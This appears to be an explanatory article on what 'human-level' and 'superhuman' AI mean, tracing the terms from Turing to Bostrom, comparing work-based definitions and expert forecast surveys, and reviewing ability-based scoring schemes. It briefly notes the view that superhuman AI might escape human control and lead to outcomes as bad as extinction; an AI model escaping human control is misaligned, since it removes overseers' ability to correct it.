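# Human-level and superhuman AI as a threshold: definitions, forecasts and the dispute over what crossing it would change

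## What "human-level" and "superhuman" AI mean

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does intellectual work about as well as people do, and superhuman AI does it better. Neither term specifies which people or which work, and much of the disagreement comes from authors making different assumptions about both. AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field is called superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI).

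Many researchers and company leaders think AI surpassing human level would be a turning point in history, after which machines would drive scientific progress and perhaps escape human control. Others think that no such point exists, or that society could pass it without much changing. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because the terms have changed meaning several times since 1950 and partly because "AI will reach human level" usually combines more than one claim.

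### Chess skill and general ability

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by searching through possible moves. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), it considered each legal move, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored each resulting position with a fast evaluation function and played the move that led to the best score. Deep Blue could score up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen.

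That procedure works only for chess. Its evaluation function scores chess positions and its search runs over chess moves, so the program could not play checkers or read a newspaper, even though it was the best chess player in the world.

This outcome surprised some people who had thought hard about minds. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though Davis allows for hindsight. The prediction had some basis in how human abilities vary. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well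 on others, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes, though what explains the pattern, and whether it reflects a single underlying ability, remains in dispute. A person's strength at one hard thing is therefore some evidence of strength at the rest. Deep Blue showed that this kind of inference can fail completely for a machine.

AI systems differ in *generality*, which is how many kinds of task they can do, and in *level*, which is how well they do them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but general. Next-word prediction is a broader task than chess because doing it well takes grammar and a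 great deal of knowledge about the world, and because people can put almost any request into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues from this that AGI arrived with language models, at a low level, and that its level has risen since. Other researchers Musser interviewed disagree. Joscha Bach, for example, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to learn from the whole internet first.

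Neither generality nor level reduces easily to a single number. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, has proposed a formal measure of generality that is distinct from degree of intelligence. But in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. Level is hard to summarize because today's AI systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. An average over such a profile can hide the weakness that matters for a given job.

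### The terms and their authors

The earliest standard reference point is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?", whose answer would depend on how people use the words, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. To meet this standard, a machine has to match a person in conversation, by any means, rather than reach a specified level of intelligence.

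At the end of the paper, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". As possible starting points, he suggested an abstract activity such as chess, or giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English. Work on chess later produced Deep Blue, and work on language, mostly without the sense organs, led to chatbots. Turing also expected machines to surpass humans. A timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes a 1951 text in which he thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

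In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design even better ones in an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Many later readers encountered Good's definition through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) quotes it in full and gives the name "Singularity" to the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, because existing models of the future would then stop working. John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, which Vinge took to mean ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge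 considered superhuman intellect the essential part of the Singularity, but thought it could come from computer networks that "wake up", people closely coupled to computers, or biological improvement of the human brain, as well as from AI. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war and the risk of arms races with molecular manufacturing. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human intelligence in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations". Recent quotations of the definition sometimes drop the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more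 about cognition than Gubrud intended. He added that these systems need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too edgy, since narrow AI is real too, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls feeling that the phrase lacked pizazz. But the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the exchange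 to around 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Both accounts say the editors learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards.

The 2007 book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. It describes a system that can take on new problems and does not compare it to humans, so a fairly unintelligent machine might qualify as AGI. The term was partly a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it caught on among people who thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna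 Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone doing narrower work, some of which later proved useful for general AI.

Most readers associate "superintelligence" with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, which uses the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom had already defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. That definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual can but are not intellects (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). It also excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, as Bostrom pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial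 Intelligence*, because chess is one narrow domain. Wilks (2019) criticizes Bostrom for warning of dangers without any detailed diagnosis of how AI works, but grants that the definition must cover many domains, since computers have long outperformed people at single tasks from arithmetic to chess.

The standard of comparison changed considerably over those six decades. Turing compared the machine with an ordinary participant in a parlour game, Good with the cleverest person alive, and Gubrud with whoever would otherwise do the job. The same system can therefore meet one author's definition and fail another's, even if both authors agree about what it can do. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Meanwhile, popular usage has shifted towards a more demanding standard. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or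 are asking whether the machine is conscious.

### Three claims about the threshold

Someone who calls human-level AI a threshold may be making any of three claims, and people often use arguments for one as if they supported the others.

The *measurement claim* is that there is a definite level to identify, so a suitable test could show whether a machine has reached it. Burnell and colleagues accept a version of this claim and propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on tasks that cover ten mental faculties. But Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, only different abilities that can get in each other's way. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, there is no single amount of intelligence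 for a machine to match.

A jagged profile of abilities also makes it hard to separate "human-level" from "superhuman". If AGI requires a machine to equal people at everything on some list, then by the time it catches up on its weakest item, it will probably be far ahead on many of the others. The first machine to qualify as human-level would then already be largely superhuman. Gubrud foresaw something like this in 1997, expecting AI to develop through varied and unexpected forms and to end up "bypassing human equivalence".

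The *practical claim* is that reaching human level would change the world abruptly. Vinge makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write more cautiously that human-level AI may lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The practical claim could be true even if human level has no precise threshold. Gubrud, for example, doubted that AI would ever match human abilities exactly but still expected it to upend economies and armies.

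"The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. An arbitrary point can still be measurable. A parent can record the day a growing child passes the average adult height, though nothing in particular happens that day. Goertzel's remark does count against the idea that human ability is a natural ceiling or resting place for machines. The early AGI researchers expected AI to surpass human ability, since they saw no reason to think humans were the pinnacle of intelligence. The remark doesn't settle whether anything abrupt would happen as AI passed that level.

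The *moral claim* is that reaching human level by itself changes what it is right to do. It concerns moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. The question is whether a machine as intelligent as a person would be owed something for that reason, or whether one far more intelligent would have a stronger claim than ours. This is easy to confuse with the practical claim, because people who expect upheaval also say that AI developers have duties, but a duty to be careful with a dangerous machine comes from the danger to us. Good was also interested in the moral side, and proposed a rule that Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. A machine could meet Gubrud's definition of AGI or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without anyone knowing whether it could suffer, because Gubrud's does not require consciousness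 and Bostrom's leaves open whether the machine has experiences.

A testing institute might find that a new system outperforms the median adult on every task in an agreed set. An economist could accept that result but still expect decades of slow change, because hospitals and courts take years to alter how they work, and see no reason to grant the system rights. The economist would then accept the measurement claim but not the other two. A philosopher might agree about the slow change but think that the choice of tasks was arbitrary and that no list could mark the threshold. The philosopher might also believe that any being with something like a person's capacity to reason and plan deserves a say in what happens to it. Both positions are logically consistent, and no test score could settle their disagreement about rights.

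In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra. By December, AI agents were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

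## Human level defined by work, and when forecasters expect it

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists this definition alongside several rival ones.

Defining human level by work avoids an argument about what intelligence is. An employer can test whether a machine can do the bookkeeping by giving it the books and checking the result. But the employer still has to decide whose bookkeeping to compare it with, which parts of the job count, how good the result must be and what it may cost. A forecaster also has to decide whether machines must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. Authors have made these five choices differently, so a forecast date means little unless the reader knows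 which choices it is based on.

### Five choices in each definition

OpenAI's charter leaves most of these questions open. It compares the systems with "humans" in general and sets no limit on cost. "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most of the wage bill. Physical work seems to count, since people pay for it. The definition doesn't require anyone to have adopted the systems, though "highly autonomous" excludes a machine that needs a person to check every step. METR prefers a narrower definition for its own purposes, AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

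In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They presumably meant a typical member of each profession, because the literal standard would be low for work such as flying an airliner or removing an appendix, which a typical human can't do.

Müller and Bostrom called this "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Later surveys kept the name but made the standard much harder to meet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The survey also defines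 full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

The newest of these definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer regular forecasting surveys, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The definition fixes the human baseline at 2025 performance, so the threshold doesn't rise if professionals get better by using AI.

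| Definition | Which workers | Which tasks | What quality | What cost | Feasible or adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | At least as good | No limit | Feasible |
| OpenAI charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Better | No limit | Feasible |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task, including physical ones | Better | Below human cost | Feasible |
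| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Better | Below human cost | Feasible |
| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better | Up to five times human cost | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |

Suppose a top professional costs an employer $100 an hour, and an AI system on the market does the same work better for $300. If it can do this across all office occupations, it meets the LEAP definition of AGI, which would allow a cost of $500. It fails HLMI because it isn't cheaper than the professional. If the price of running it falls to $30, it meets HLMI's cost condition for office work but still fails overall, because it can't wire a house. If a company instead builds machines that do everything better and more cheaply, including physical work, but keeps them for its own use, they meet the definition of HLMI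 but not LEAP's definition of AGI, because nobody can buy them.

The standard of quality matters just as much. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. In mid-2024, models succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at over 70%. If the trend continues, the best models will have success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only at "minimally sufficient quality". An employer who wants acceptable work at a low price may need nothing better. But a system could reach those figures without outperforming a single professional, and the study leaves out tasks that a language model could not attempt.

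### What AI researchers predicted

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to every researcher they could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for a response and received 2,778, from 15% of the working addresses. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and they now mainly show what researchers thought in the year after ChatGPT came out.

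Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for example the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for waiting times) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the group's forecast is

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

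and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. That need not be the date the middle respondent would give. If half of the respondents were sure of 2030 and the other half were sure of 2130, the averaged curve would sit at exactly 50% for a century, and a few changed minds could move the headline date from one end to the other. The real answers were less polarized than that, but they varied widely.

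Grace and colleagues reported forecasts of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. Both 50% dates had moved closer since the summer of 2022, from 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

The format of the question had a large effect. A random half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, while the rest were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Because respondents were assigned at random, this 17-year gap must come almost entirely from the wording, and it is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That shift is probably real, because both surveys mixed the two formats in the same way. Even the 34-year answer was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of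 37 years.

The team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for FAOL to 2098. Respondents' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 by the end of 2024. The response rate fell to 10%, and the analysis included 1,580 people after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

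Low response rates raise the suspicion that people with strong views about AI are more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The 2023 round gives her some support, since the invitations described the subject only vaguely and just 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. A more serious weakness is that industry researchers were underrepresented. In 2023 they were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The leading AI companies have also been publishing less at the venues from which the survey draws its names, so the people who work with the strongest systems probably had too little weight in 2024 as well.

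### Why every job comes 69 years after every task

The 2023 forecasts put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, which is hard to make sense of. If an occupation consists of tasks, and machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The gap has appeared in every round of the survey, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

One proposed explanation is that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, as stated in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). That would explain a long delay, but the FAOL and HLMI questions both included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have ignored it because "occupation" and "labor" bring employers and unions to mind, but they would have had to ignore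 it much more often for FAOL than for HLMI.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their FAOL forecasts could account for wars and collapses. This difference probably explains little of the gap between the two forecasts, because the gap appears early. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance only by 2037. For disruption to cause that delay, respondents would have had to think science was very likely to break down within about a decade.

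The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably be more cautious about all jobs than someone asked about "every task" without considering specific jobs first.

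If that is right, respondents should also give a specific, difficult task a later date than "every task", even though this is logically impossible. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that in the December 2024 round, the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The same survey put HLMI, which includes that task, at 2042. In 2023, too, the dates for surgeons and AI researchers fell after the date for HLMI. So the inconsistency isn't only between tasks and occupations. Respondents seem to judge the general phrase and the concrete case without checking one against the other. Of the 18 individual tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 rounds, while HLMI had moved earlier.

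None of this shows which date is better. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own subfields had come towards human level, then extended each answer in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL and so slightly favors the earlier date. But a subfield such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, so the projection is weak evidence about the last and hardest tasks.

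### Other forecasters, other dates

LEAP's organizers instead look for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and people from policy organizations. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are named for their unusual accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

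In the panel's eighth wave of questions, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at some point, a condition people can easily omit when quoting it. An 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, combined with a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance rises to about 60% by 2065, so AGI probably becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying group medians. In 2024, researchers gave an earlier date, 2042, for HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI is an easier target that leaves out physical work and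 may cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's later date may partly reflect its requirement that the system be on sale. Still, the gap suggests that differences between groups of forecasters and methods of asking can outweigh differences between definitions.

A third group expects human level much sooner. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters also saw a greater than 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, a view that Epoch AI calls fairly common within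 the AI safety community.

This group and the published researchers answered at nearly the same time, so their dates are useful to compare. Epoch AI defines HLMI in the same words as Grace and colleagues, "every task better and more cheaply", and takes it to include robotics. On that reading, both groups answered the same question, and the newsletter's followers expected HLMI 12 years earlier than the researchers did. But the survey's organizers describe it differently. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Respondents who had that version in mind were not forecasting when AI could do physical work such as plumbing, and this difference in definition would explain some of the 12-year gap.

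In the most recent poll, from October 2026, the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which puts the median answer around 2030. With only 103 respondents, the poll is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Cybernews also defined AGI by ability rather than employment, as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. The definition had no condition on cost. A researcher could therefore believe that AGI in this sense had arrived and that HLMI was decades away.

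### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, the one of three scenarios closest to what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The survey had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would *choose* each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely they themselves thought each scenario was.

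An expected share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster might expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, well above the 10% chance the panelist gives it.

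The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, showed that even a perfect reasoner would need to know the scoring rule to answer well. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer in the example above would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially after reading three and a half pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Some panelists probably gave their own probability and others a predicted vote share, and nobody can now separate the two.

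The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because votes can be counted and used to score the forecasters, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the flaw in this question did not undermine the rest. But two panelists can give the same answer, one because they expect rapid progress and the other because they expect their colleagues to be wrong. titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability, even though nobody could score it.

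The scenarios drew a separate objection. Murphy and colleagues describe the "slow" one as a plateau close to present capabilities, but an earlier post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), calls it nearly AGI or AGI outright. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose, and making such an advanced world the lowest option may have raised all the forecasts.

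The 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for a probability, but the event being forecast is still a vote. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100, leaves out the vote. A footnote in the same post describes the target as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Requiring top performance makes this standard stricter than the 90th percentile, though it is looser in another respect.

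### How the forecasts have fared

No forecast of HLMI or AGI has been resolved in a way that everyone accepts. Forecasts of smaller steps have been, and most of the wrong ones erred in the same direction.

The METR benchmark that forecasters watch most closely measures a model's *time horizon*. METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds a given share of the time. When the eighth wave of the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was close to the level the panel had forecast, but it came less than three weeks after the survey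 opened, when the panel had expected it to take eight months.

Mathematics surprised forecasters more. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd notes that almost nobody had predicted such progress in mathematics.

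A 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, but the timing is harder to excuse. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, and OpenAI's announcement came about a year after the forecast. The published researchers' median forecast was 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

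Todd compared a range of forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was, superforecasters and the public most of all. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were somewhat too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

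However, checking long-range forecasts early will turn up more predictions that were too slow than too fast, even if both errors are equally common. If someone predicts that a model will first reach a certain score in 2030 and one reaches it in 2026, we already know the prediction was too slow, but if it was too fast, we can't know that until 2030.

The AI Digest survey is a fairer test, because all of its questions came due at the end of 2025. Its median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a set of programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They also expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to be about half the actual figure. On this test, respondents still mostly underestimated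 progress, but the errors were much smaller, at least among people who already expected fast progress.

This group was about right on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that HLMI is on course for the group's median date of 2030, an inference the AI Futures Project calls naive. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. A person can correctly predict that models will master a benchmark and still think, as some did, that benchmarks reveal little about the remaining distance to human level. Most of these tests have clear instructions and quick feedback, and much paid work has neither. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

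*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Roughly, this means that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This covers a single occupation, so it falls far short of HLMI. But it is one of the four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about in 2023, and their respondents did not expect machines to be able to take it over until after 2047.

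## Human level defined by cognitive abilities

A machine could take over a bookkeeper's job without being able to follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation. Definitions based on work count only what someone would pay for, so several groups of researchers have defined human level by mental abilities instead, such as memory, reasoning and perception. They still have to choose which people to compare the machine with and how to combine its results on many separate abilities into a verdict. The method of combining them can matter more than the results themselves. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it was more than halfway to human level by one way of averaging its ten scores and at zero by another.

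### Levels set by percentiles

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they are narrow (built for a clearly limited set of tasks) or general (able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks). They define five levels of performance and assign some of the systems of the time to them.

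| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
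| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish | None |

In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but it performed most other tasks at the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI. They think OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, fits the Exceptional level better.

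The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. Most adults speak one or two languages and have never written a computer program or drafted a contract. A Competent AGI would have to match the median person who has the relevant skill on most cognitive tasks, which no single person comes close to doing.

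The paper includes no test. It does not list the tasks that make up a "wide range" or fix the share that a system must pass. It says that share would probably be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. It suggests a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, including some that check whether a system can learn a new skill and asks for help when it should. A tester could refute a claim that a system had reached a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system would reach the level once it passed most of the tasks, old and new, and its remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice. But without a list of tasks, two laboratories could follow the paper and still place the same system at different levels.

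### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It provides a list of these abilities and a way to score them. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests draw. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

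Hendrycks and colleagues score a machine on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. They divide those points among narrower abilities and test the machine on each. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding a rule from examples), 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 because it earned half the points for induction, none for adapting to feedback and full marks on the rest.

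| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented facts |
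| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, finding paths through mazes |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

A machine earns no extra points for superhuman performance. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) notes that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but this earned it only 3 of the 10 points for speed. It earned none for tasks such as reacting quickly to an image or moving a mouse pointer.

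Models of that generation scored zero on long-term memory storage because they stopped learning when their training ended and began each new session afresh. They therefore failed tasks such as recalling an address the user had mentioned earlier in the day. Users could get around this by putting everything relevant into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong working memory to make up for a missing long-term memory. This works for a set of computer files but comes to require a lot of computation, and it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

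Most educated people would also fall short of 100%, because that score requires mastering everything on the list, from calculus to judging music. The tests are descriptions of tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

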